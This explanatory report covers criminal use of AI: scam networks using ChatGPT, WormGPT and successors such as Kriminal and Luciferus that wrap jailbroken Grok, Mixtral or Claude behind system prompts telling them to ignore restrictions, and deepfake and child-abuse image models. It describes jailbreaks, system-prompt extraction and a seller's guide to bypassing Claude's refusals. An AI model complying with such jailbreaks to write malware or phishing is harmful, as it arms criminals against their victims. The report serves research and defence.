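The cases in that report mostly fit this description. One group, whose activity overlapped with known phishing campaigns against Taiwan's semiconductor industry, used ChatGPT to write polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and to speed up routine programming. Its members discussed encryption in detail but used a simple fixed key, and they left implausible contact details in their email signatures. A scam centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT for fraudulent messages, staff schedules and dormitory assignments.

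OpenAI discovers some of this misuse through its own monitoring. In June 2025, it reported that its cyber abuse detection system had identified the developer of the ScopeCreep malware, despite the developer's efforts to stay hidden. OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the hosting site to take down the code. Other discoveries depend on chance or tips. One Cambodian scam operation sent a text message to an OpenAI investigator, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

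Banned scammers often try to start again with small changes. One network told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many people see as a sign of AI writing. Other groups use several companies' models. The group that wrote the polite emails was also looking into using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to automate more of its work.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait". A network that very likely operated from Cambodia ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Social media advertisements led them to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and human scammers using ChatGPT then pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. OpenAI banned a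 cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

Scammers who use a model to write their text still have to find an audience. OpenAI concluded that the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded. It saw a similar pattern in influence campaigns, where some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views and others from the same batch received almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were much more popular.

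OpenAI has an interest in playing down what its models add, and it cannot see what users do with the output elsewhere. Its finding that the models gave attackers no novel capability is also narrow, because a model can be useful to attackers even if they could have found the same help in public sources. In "Date Bait", ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, which may have made the business much easier to run even though translation is not a new capability. The intrusions that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which AI agents carried out much of the work, are harder to describe as faster versions of old methods.

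OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The comparison is uncertain because people checking a suspicious message usually say so, while scammers have reason to hide their purpose.

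## WormGPT and the sale of unrestricted chatbots

In the summer of 2023 a small group of programmers sold cybercriminals a chatbot called WormGPT, which they advertised as an alternative to ChatGPT without its restrictions. The service lasted about two months. Other sellers have used the name ever since. Researchers who have managed to examine the chatbots on sale have mostly found them running on well-known models from companies such as OpenAI, xAI and Mistral AI.

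### The original service

A programmer using the name "Last" announced WormGPT on a hacking forum in March 2023 and began selling it in June. It cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the security company Cato Networks. The programmer promised buyers they could use it for "all sorts of illegal stuff".

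On August 8, Krebs on Security (2023), the website of the investigative journalist Brian Krebs, identified Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old from Porto. Morais had told other forum members his first name and his country, and the forum let anyone look up his earlier usernames, one of which led to his social media accounts. In an interview, he said that about 200 customers had paid and that other programmers had done roughly two-thirds of the work. WormGPT closed the same day, and its makers blamed the publicity.

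Morais told Krebs that since its launch WormGPT had run on GPT-J, the open-weight model that Kilcher had turned into GPT-4chan. He called WormGPT's dataset enormous but did not say what was in it. No outsider is known to have examined the model's weights or training data, so it is unclear whether the makers fine-tuned GPT-J on criminal material or only added a chat interface to it.

The evidence about the quality of WormGPT's output is just as weak. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email that would pressure an employee into paying a fake invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". Two readers who commented on Krebs's article thought the same email had the usual warning signs of a scam. Last told forum members that malware written by WormGPT would evade almost every antivirus program, but Morais told Krebs that the service was no different from any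 other uncensored AI or a jailbroken ChatGPT. Morais's statement is easier to believe because it could only hurt sales, although by then he had reason to make his product sound harmless. He said he had started blocking requests about ransomware, financial crime and several other subjects.

Some buyers paid for WormGPT and never received access. This happened to Lin, Liao and colleagues at Indiana University, who studied 14 services of this kind in *Malla* (2024), and people on hacking forums reported the same experience.

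The researchers also traced 84 payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used, and put its income from them at $28,325. This is almost certainly too high. The payments added up to 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, worth roughly $10,000 to $12,000 at that summer's prices. They valued the bitcoin at $26,783 and the ether at $1,542, close to the price of a single coin of each in October 2023, so they seem to have mistaken the price of one coin for the total. The lower figure averages about $120 to $140 a payment, which fits the €109 monthly price they found in WormGPT's listing. The payments ran until September 12, so some customers apparently paid after the service had closed.

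### Two later WormGPTs

Two other sellers advertised new chatbots under the WormGPT name, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Customers used both chatbots through the messaging app Telegram, where the first had a channel with about 7,500 members. Simonovich obtained access to both, and each wrote, on request, a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows computer.

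Simonovich then jailbroke the chatbots to learn which models they ran on. The 2025 chatbot responded that it ran on Grok, the hosted model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It also output its system prompt, which told Grok to act as WormGPT and ignore its restrictions. Within a few days the seller rewrote the prompt to keep it secret, but Simonovich extracted the new version too.

The 2024 chatbot's system prompt mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and the chatbot gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, such as how many of its internal sub-networks process each word fragment. The prompt is the stronger evidence, because Mixtral's design is public and a chatbot can repeat facts about a model other than itself. Simonovich thinks the seller probably also fine-tuned Mixtral on criminal material, but offers no direct evidence. The prompt had to include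 an instruction not to answer as ordinary Mixtral would, which suggests that the model could still behave that way.

Neither seller had built a new model. Even if the seller of the Mixtral version did fine-tune it, the result was a modified copy of Mistral AI's model. A system prompt is text that the service places before each customer's message, and it doesn't change the model's weights. A chatbot made this way from Grok has the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes as Grok, and it stops working if xAI closes the seller's account. The seller adds a brand name, a way to pay and a ready-made jailbreak, much like the Telegram bot that resold access to OpenAI's API in early 2023.

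ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) sorts most other unrestricted chatbots on sale into jailbreaks of mainstream models, API access resold at a higher price, and scams whose sellers take the customer's money and disappear. It calls criminal models trained from scratch "vanishingly rare". Sellers now use the name WormGPT freely. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that the current versions share no code with the original, and ThreatDown found one marketed to security professionals as an "Ethical Hacking AI".

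### Kriminal, Luciferus and Trim's platform

Security companies described three newer products in the summer of 2026. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examines Kriminal, a website that anyone can find through Google. Sophos discovered Luciferus through an advertisement on a hacking forum on August 24 (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). Cato Networks followed a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim, who built a tool for finding weaknesses in websites (Maor, 2026, *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*).

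| | Kriminal | Luciferus | Trim's platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free tier, then $12.99 to $99 a month, or 10 cents a message | $35 to $75 a month on the forum; $22 to $47.14 on its own website | Free for the first 50 testers |
| Advertised ability | Writes attack code, compiles dossiers on people, traces cryptocurrency | Answers any request; offers private models to larger customers | Scans a website and writes a report in under ten minutes |
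| Outside test | Questions about its model and instructions | One request for malware, which produced code that Sophos did not run | No known test |
| Underlying model | Mainly Grok; its code also lists Claude, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 | Possibly Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba | Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5 |
| Evidence for the model | The website's code and the chatbot's answers | Sophos's assessment, with low confidence | Trim's own posts |
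| Provider's answer | No public word from xAI or Anthropic when the findings came out | No known answer | No known answer |

Kriminal's sellers told buyers that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown disproved this with the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. The code listed the service's suppliers, mainly xAI, and the billing pages where the operators bought more credit. When ThreatDown asked the chatbot to drop its character, it said it was Grok 4. ThreatDown treats this answer as consistent with the code, but the only Grok models the code listed were versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown also warns that operators can make a chatbot give any answer they like. The code is therefore better evidence than the chatbot's answer. It is good evidence for Grok but weaker for Claude, which Kriminal offers for long documents at 15 cents a message, because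 it doesn't show how the operators obtained access.

ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular criminal AI tools. On Kriminal's homepage, its operators claimed 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, an average of eight each. At 10 cents per message, that would have brought in $1,840. Unused subscription allowances would raise the total, but even by the operators' own count, the business was tiny.

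xAI's rules forbid both jailbreaking Grok and reselling its output. According to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026), neither xAI nor Anthropic had said publicly whether it had acted against the accounts behind the service. ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part of the operation. That is a fair description of the web host and the payment company. xAI is in a much better position, since it supplies the main model and Kriminal attaches the same block of jailbreak text to every request. Closing the account would at least cost the operators time.

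The sellers of Luciferus claimed to have their own model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm this and noted that many supposedly original models are fine-tuned open-weight models or existing models with a new system prompt. When Sophos researchers asked the cheapest tier for a simple program to control someone else's computer, Luciferus supplied the code with an explanation in Russian. The test shows that Luciferus will answer a direct request for malware, but not whether the malware works.

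Trim first posted a guide to getting past Claude's refusals. Maor dates it to March 13, but *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives March 31. In the guide, Trim also told readers where to buy a Claude API key for $4. Rapid7 describes a wider trade in stolen AI accounts and API keys, and another group resold stolen access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. On June 21, Trim presented the finished platform. It used Claude to follow up on the most serious weaknesses, GLM-5 (a Chinese open-weight model) to write the reports, and 14 conventional scanning tools for the remaining work.

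Trim was still giving away access to the platform and looking for partners to help him make money from it, although Maor describes it as "commercially deployed". The account is based on Trim's posts, and nobody has measured what Claude added to the other 14 tools. Maor is also alarmed that Trim claimed to have adapted a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5. Maor presents such prompts as the main barrier to misuse, but refusals come mostly from safety training, and customers who use a model through an API normally write their own system prompt.

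### Hosted and downloadable base models

A seller who uses Grok or Claude has to get past the provider's safeguards with every request. In Kriminal's case, the jailbreak got Grok to answer requests it would otherwise have refused, and any filters xAI had on the answers did not stop the service. Account checks also failed to stop the operators from buying credit for a business that openly broke xAI's rules.

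The provider can still fix all of these failures, if necessary by withdrawing the model. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had obtained stopped working, although OpenAI withdrew the models from all customers and was not targeting criminals.

If the base model is downloadable, its maker can't stop misuse by closing accounts or tightening filters. GPT-J had no built-in refusals. Mixtral does refuse some requests, but a seller can suppress its refusals with a system prompt or train them away without Mistral AI seeing the attempt. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* describes Nytheon AI, another criminal service, which used a long system prompt to suppress refusals in several downloadable models. Mistral AI released Mixtral under a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people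 use the model for, so the seller may not have broken the licence.

Sophos expects services like Luciferus to last longer than those that depend on jailbreaking a hosted model, because no provider can patch them. The reasoning is sound, but sellers can often replace a jailbreak that stops working, and the limited data do not clearly support the prediction. Four of the nine services in *Malla* were still working in March 2024, three using jailbreak prompts and one using a downloadable model without refusals.

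Sellers also don't always run downloadable models themselves. Kriminal reached Llama and Mistral Large through OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many models. OpenRouter could close Kriminal's account, just as xAI could. A seller can avoid that kind of control only by running the model on computers he owns or rents, which is expensive for a large model.

### What the closure of WormGPT changed

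WormGPT's closure did not shrink the market. The number of advertisements Lin and colleagues found for such products rose from two to 12 in July and August 2023, as WormGPT became famous and then shut down. Its own sales page was still online in June 2024. The closure may have prevented some further growth, but other sellers also learned from the publicity that caused it that there was demand, and that the name was worth copying.

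New services have kept appearing. Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts* reports that a "WormGPT 4" went on sale in September 2025 at about $220 for lifetime access. Ticong's *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (August 2026) describes another service, MessiahGPT. The security company Trellix could not verify the claims made for it.

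Advertisements are a poor measure of what criminals can obtain. Lin and colleagues also paid for FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and received neither. But two of the services they tested, DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, produced malicious code that compiled and evaded antivirus scanners. Even the most expensive such service cost only $199 a month, while a ready-made computer worm on the same forums sold for $399.

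Free alternatives make the closure of any one seller matter even less. In July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on a public sharing site that were described by their uploaders as free of refusals. People had downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. ThreatDown thinks a criminal who can run a model at home would easily choose one of these over GhostGPT, a criminal chatbot that costs $50 a week. In 2023 a reader of Krebs's article asked why WormGPT had any customers when uncensored models were free, and the answer is probably convenience.

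ThreatDown puts these numbers under the heading "Millions of malicious models", although it counted thousands of models, and a model without refusals is not necessarily malicious. Researchers and novelists also use such models, and one person can download many copies. In the same report, ThreatDown, which sells the kind of protection it recommends, tells companies that they have six months to prepare for much more capable criminal AI. Cato's report on the two WormGPTs also ends with advice to use Cato's products. The companies' technical findings are more reliable than their forecasts, partly because the findings are less useful for selling protection. For example, a supposedly new criminal AI is less frightening if it turns out to be Grok at a higher price.

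Researchers with nothing to sell are less alarmed. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found that criminals who take up AI mostly use ordinary commercial products, and that beginners get little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation. They also think commentators exaggerate the role of jailbroken chatbots in teaching people to hack, since newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the instruction. Their study covers small-scale criminals on forums, not organised crime groups or government hackers.

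None of the reports on WormGPT, its two successors, Kriminal, Luciferus or Trim's platform identifies a victim of an attack made with these tools, though this is only weak evidence that there were no victims. The only recorded losses are those of customers who paid for WormGPT and got nothing.

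## Image models fine-tuned on the likeness of real people

People who make deepfake image models usually retrain an existing model, whereas most sellers of criminal chatbots had only renamed someone else's. They fine-tune an open-weight image generator on photographs of a real person, and the resulting model can produce realistic new pictures of that person, including sexual ones, without the person's knowledge. By the end of 2024, more than 34,000 such models were available on Civitai, a site for sharing image models that was founded in 2022 and had about 3 million registered users at the time.

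Reporters and academics discovered the scale of the practice by counting the models, which Civitai listed publicly with names, tags and download figures.

### The Oxford study

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted deepfake models in two ways. They used only metadata, such as names, tags and descriptions, and did not generate any images for ethical reasons.

The study began with all 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". The earliest dated from November 2022, and users had downloaded the models 14.9 million times in total. Four in five were LoRA files, small add-ons that work with a base model. Uploaders used "celebrity" loosely. More than 1,000 of the models had tags connecting their subjects with Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers there. One user had uploaded 975 models, while about half of the 2,804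 uploaders had shared only one. The models had earned roughly $1,500 in tips altogether, so tips were probably not much of a motive.

The second count covered 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out those that few people had downloaded. Flux is an open-weight image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The researchers judged from each variant's name and description whether its maker meant it to imitate a real person.

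| Base model and site | Variants examined | Deepfake variants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion on Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Flux on Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |
| Flux on Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14% |

Of these 2,081 deepfake variants, 96% imitated women. The researchers did not calculate this percentage for the full set of 34,439, but that set appears similar. Among its 100 most downloaded models, 97 imitated women, one a man and two groups.

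Uploads of models of celebrities to Civitai jumped in the month Flux was released, and reached almost 2,400 in December 2024. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to cheaper fine-tuning, and conclude that ordinary computer users could now make a deepfake model.

### The people imitated

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found nearly the same total using a different label. They collected metadata on 40.6 million images and 231,252 models that users had posted on Civitai up to the end of 2024. Of the models, 221,304 were adapters, a category that includes LoRA files, and 33,804 of these (15%) had a "person of interest" flag, which marks models of real people. The Oxford researchers had relied on a tag that uploaders chose, so the agreement lends their count some support, although both counts would miss models with neither label.

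To find out whom the adapters imitated, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and used three language models to identify each person. They kept an answer only if at least two of the models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. After they grouped the adapters that imitated the same person, 8,243 people remained. Actors were the largest group among both women and men. The second-largest group was adult performers among the women and public figures among the men.

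This method works only for people whom a language model can recognise, so it misses nearly everyone without a public record. Evidence about such people comes from Civitai's "bounties", which let users offer payment for a model or image. When Civitai introduced the feature, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one request for a model of a private person with no significant online presence. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) later examined 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed 323 requests for real people, 289 of them women. In four cases the requester claimed to be the subject or the subject's spouse, but nobody could check these claims.

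Wagner and Cetinic also found that the share of images on Civitai rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The label can cover violence as well as nudity, and the automatic classifiers behind such ratings wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. The trend is also a poor measure of deepfakes, because many of the images showed cartoon characters or invented people, and Civitai's ban on sexual images of real people gave anyone who made them good reason to keep them elsewhere.

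### What downloads can show

The 14.9 million downloads average about 430 per model, but the 100 most popular models account for nearly a tenth of the total. The total doesn't show how many images people made, because one downloaded copy may have produced thousands and another none. Some downloads were also for research, such as those by Wagner and Cetinic, who studied how people had trained the adapters.

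The labels are weak evidence of what people wanted the models for. Of the 34,439 models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw". These figures probably understate sexual use, because an uploader who advertised it risked having the model removed. But a university press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), overstates it by describing the models in general as intended for making sexualised images of women without their consent. Some users may have wanted fan art or satire, and two of the models that Civitai later deleted imitated Vladimir Putin.

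Stronger evidence of sexual use comes from journalists. 404 Media repeatedly reported that people were using Civitai's models to make pornography of real people, and WIRED notes that leaked data from image generators has shown users making explicit pictures of people they know. Neither of the two large studies traced an image to the person it depicted, so they can't show how many women these models have harmed.

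### Filters and site rules

Filters offered little protection because users can remove them from a downloaded model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that developers could remove more sexual material from the training data, but warn that this would have limited effect because users can easily fine-tune the model afterwards.

The main remaining barrier was the hosting sites' rules. Civitai prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context", but applied this only to images on its pages, not to what a model could produce elsewhere. An uploader could comply by advertising a model with clothed pictures. People could ask Civitai to remove their likeness, but they had to discover the model first. Civitai also ranked the most successful makers of celebrity models on a leaderboard.

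Hawkins and colleagues understood Hugging Face's rules to prohibit content published without the consent of the people it represents. They found no mention of consent in any of the model descriptions they examined, so all 197 deepfake variants they identified on the site probably broke the rules. But 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned models of real people.

Ghosh and colleagues found that even Civitai's clearest rule, an August 2024 ban on bounties for depictions of real people, did not stop such requests. Civitai displayed a notice on some of these bounties stating that only non-sexual images were allowed and offering the person depicted a way to have the request removed. The researchers found the notice on 86% of the non-explicit requests for real people but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58%, a rough figure given the small sample).

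### Why Civitai removed the models

On May 22, 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images depicting real people, whether or not the person was famous or the content was sexual. The ban covered fan art of Indiana Jones with Harrison Ford's face.

The immediate reason for removing the models was financial. After pressure from payment companies, described in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai had already stopped creators from earning money from such content and made it harder to find. It then lost its card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that users would no longer be able to buy memberships or the site's virtual currency by card from May 23. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) said that removing the models was a condition for continuing talks with new payment partners,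 and that the site had to finish removing them that week.

Civitai also cited new laws, including the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed a few days earlier. The Act can't explain why the ban was so broad or so hasty, because it covers intimate images, not ordinary portraits, and gave websites a year to prepare for its removal requirements. Payment companies brought about the ban within weeks, which years of critical reporting and Civitai's own rules had failed to do.

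### Where the models went

Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to significantly hamper the production of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily". Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, well above the two studies' earlier counts of about 34,000. Uploads at December's rate would explain only part of the difference, so the studies had probably missed some models, or uploads had sped up.

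Users began organising an archive earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change, and the announcement gave uploaders a further short period to save copies before Civitai removed their models. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, which did not respond to the outlet's questions. That is about a tenth of the deleted models, not counting copies on other sites and private computers.

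Many creators moved to another model-sharing site, but 404 Media (2025) reported that it soon restricted depictions of celebrities too, again because of payment companies. This pressure worked only because the sites needed to take payments, and it has no effect on people who already have the model files.

After the ban, Ghosh and colleagues also still found bounties for likenesses of real people on Civitai when they wrote up their study (published in January 2026), though some may have been old requests that nobody had deleted. In July 2026 Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project told WIRED that Hugging Face still had dozens of models naming real people. He was describing only models that openly named their subjects, so the site had not necessarily removed most of the 5,000.

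Nobody has measured whether people made fewer deepfakes after the ban. It probably stopped some casual users, who could no longer search one large site for a famous name. But by 2026 they often didn't need a model of a particular person. The European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face with a photograph of a clothed woman. The tools were presented as general image editors, and seven of them made her topless on a plain request, without the researchers having to get around any safeguard. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that 3% of tools have any moderation.

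AI Forensics also set up decoy editing tools that recorded requests without producing images. In a week, the tools received more than 1,000 requests, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about three-fifths of all requests) sought to undress or sexualise the person in a submitted photograph. Most appeared to concern ordinary people. Those who found the decoys may not be typical of Hugging Face's users, but their requests show what they wanted more directly than download counts do.

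Hugging Face can prevent this more easily than it can stop the use of downloaded models, because the editing tools run on its own site. Paul Bouchaud, a lead researcher on the project, told WIRED that the company could easily filter the tools' inputs and outputs but left this to their developers, most of whom added no filters.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a US federal law against publishing intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. People who post such images face fines and imprisonment, and websites and apps that mainly carry users' content must give victims a way to report the images, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. After a report, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and any copies.

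The second part took effect in May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it and sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. In September, the FTC asked victims to report platforms that missed the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Enforcement thus depends partly on victims finding the images, reporting them to the platform, and complaining to the FTC if the platform doesn't act.

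Prosecutors can seize entire websites. *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* (Bradbury, 2026) describes the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites, which took place in September 2026 and disrupted access to videos depicting about 1,200 people. The Manhattan district attorney is a local prosecutor, so the seizure was separate from the FTC's work.

All these measures deal with published images. A woman can use the Act to have a sexual deepfake of herself taken off a website, but not to have the model that produced it removed. The Act's removal procedure also can't help her if someone makes such pictures and keeps them on a private computer, and she may not know they exist.

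Some governments have begun to target the tools. Minnesota passed a law in 2026 against "nudification" technology, and xAI, the maker of Grok, sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns such apps but argues that the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. According to WIRED, the EU and the UK also planned to ban "nudify" apps by the end of 2026. Such laws are hard to write. A ban on apps that advertise undressing would miss the tools that AI Forensics tested, while a ban on any software capable of it could cover a great many ordinary image editors.

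## Image models fine-tuned to produce child sexual abuse imagery

Offenders have fine-tuned open-weight image models to produce sexual abuse imagery of children, using the same methods others used to make deepfake models of adults. Some of these models generate images of real children whose abuse was photographed years ago. Their makers don't list them on a public site with download figures, so nobody can count them as the Oxford researchers counted celebrity models. Most of what is known comes from police, courts and hotlines that trace abuse imagery.

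### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The Internet Watch Foundation is one of the very few bodies in Britain legally permitted to view and keep abuse imagery. Its analysts spotted the first AI-generated examples in the spring of 2023, and it published its first report on them that October, an update in July 2024 and *Harm without limits* in March 2026. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), the number of AI-related reports the foundation acted on rose by 380% in 2024, when realistic AI videos first appeared.

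The 2025 figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. It also gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 combined, and subtracting the 2025 figures gives the missing ones for 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI CSAM | 193 | 491 |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
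| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 |

The foundation's most quoted statistic, a 26,385% increase in videos, is correct but starts from only 13 videos. The combined total of images and videos rose by about 15%, while still images fell by about a third. Analysts believe some offenders switched from images to video after developers released several open-weight video models in 2025, though the foundation doesn't record this.

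The Internet Watch Foundation warns that its counts depend partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports. Each report contained an average of about 36 images and videos in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so a single large discovery can noticeably change a year's total. The figures are good evidence that realistic AI videos went from rare to common, but they can't show how fast production grew.

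The Internet Watch Foundation acted on 449,298 abuse images in 2025, and its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts the AI share at 1%. Analysts placed 65% of AI-generated videos in the most severe of the three categories used in British law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

The foundation found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). Pandey gives the 2025 total as 4,512, while the foundation's own annual figures give 4,586.

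The true amount is certainly larger than the Internet Watch Foundation's count, because the foundation can't see files that offenders keep on their own devices or exchange through encrypted services. It may also have counted some AI images as photographs. Analysts used to notice an overly polished look in AI images, but in 2025 they found many that were as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. The foundation reports that its experts can often identify an image as synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the event never took place.

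There are only scattered counts of the models themselves. Analysts who examined one forum in December 2025 found 202 models, some made to imitate identified victims, child actors or young athletes. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Neither count shows how many people used the models.

### Harm to children in the images

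A model fine-tuned on photographs of a known victim can produce new abuse images of that person indefinitely. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a woman it calls Olivia, who was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Her abuser's photographs still circulate online, and analysts have found several LoRA files that offenders trained on them. Removing the original pictures from a website or imprisoning her abuser would not affect these files.

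Another survivor, Megan, told The Guardian in 2024 that the possibility of such images made abuse from more than a decade earlier feel ongoing. She feared that someone could alter her pictures to suggest she had not been harmed. Some of the harm to a survivor therefore comes from knowing that anyone with the photographs could do this, even if she never learns whether anyone has.

The best figures on survivors' experience come from a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection of people whose abuse had been photographed or filmed. Nearly 70% constantly feared being recognised by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had already happened. The survey predates image generators, so it didn't measure how much synthetic images add to this fear. But a stranger who recognises someone from an image is unlikely to know or care whether it is synthetic, so synthetic images plausibly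 carry the same danger.

Some offenders also make money from these models. The Internet Watch Foundation found subscription services that let customers generate images from a choice of child models, some clearly based on known victims.

Children with no history of abuse have become victims too. In Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward in 2023 after boys used an app to make fake nude pictures of them. In 2024 people in South Korea circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes through Telegram groups that covered more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. Teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. These cases have identified victims and suspects, so they are some of the firmest evidence of harm. But they involved ready-made "nudify" tools, and it is unclear whether anyone had fine-tuned the underlying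 models for use on children.

### Does AI imagery lead to further abuse?

The evidence that viewing AI CSAM leads people to abuse children is much weaker. The Internet Watch Foundation states that such imagery fuels sexual interest in children and increases the risk of abuse in person. One of its sources is a 2025 paper by Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material: What's the Harm?* The paper describes harms including new images of past victims, images of children who were never abused, and the use of fake images for grooming and blackmail. It also argues that easier access to such material through AI may draw new people into offending, but presents this as a risk, not a measured effect.

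The foundation also cites a survey that the Finnish charity Protect Children published in 2021. Of 5,171 respondents, 44% said that viewing abuse material had made them think about seeking contact with a child, and 37% said they had sought it. The respondents were self-selected dark web users, and the survey had no comparison group and predates today's image generators. It shows that many people who view abuse material are dangerous, but it does not show that viewing the material made them dangerous.

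American judges who looked at the research in 2026 called it inconclusive. They cited a report by the US Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines. The report found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. But the commission had concluded in an earlier report that, according to most research, viewing such material does not cause sex offences unless other risk factors are present. Both reports concern abuse imagery in general.

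The foundation found no evidence for the claim that synthetic images could give people with a sexual interest in children a harmless substitute, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn against that claim. The images would not be harmless if their makers had trained the model on photographs of real abuse. The harm to recognisable children is therefore a much stronger reason for banning these models than any predicted effect on viewers.

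### The burden on investigators

When police find an unfamiliar abuse image, they try to identify the child, who may still be in danger. If the image is synthetic, they may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of online abuse from American technology companies, has warned that even images of invented children strain police resources and hamper the search for real victims.

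NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from the association of US state attorneys general, notes that NCMEC flagged only about 4,700 of its roughly 36.2 million reports in 2023 as involving generative AI. But even a small number of convincing fakes creates doubt about other images, and at first this was a greater difficulty than the number of reports. An offender can claim that a genuine photograph is AI-generated, which the Internet Watch Foundation calls the "deepfake defence", or alter it so that it looks synthetic.

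New synthetic images also get past tools that look for known files. British border officers can scan a phone in about 15 seconds for material in the national Child Abuse Image Database, but the scan can't detect images that police have not yet added, and models can produce new ones on demand. Once police and hotlines find an image, they can add it to their lists, which helps them catch later copies. The evidence for all these burdens is mostly testimony from investigators, so it is hard to say how much of their time synthetic images take up.

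### Why hosted safeguards don't reach these models

Offenders who run a downloaded model on their own computers avoid a provider's filters and monitoring. The Internet Watch Foundation found that members of some dark web forums advise one another against hosted generators because they worry that a provider's records could identify them, and that some forums ban people who use these services. Account records may therefore deter these offenders even when a filter would fail.

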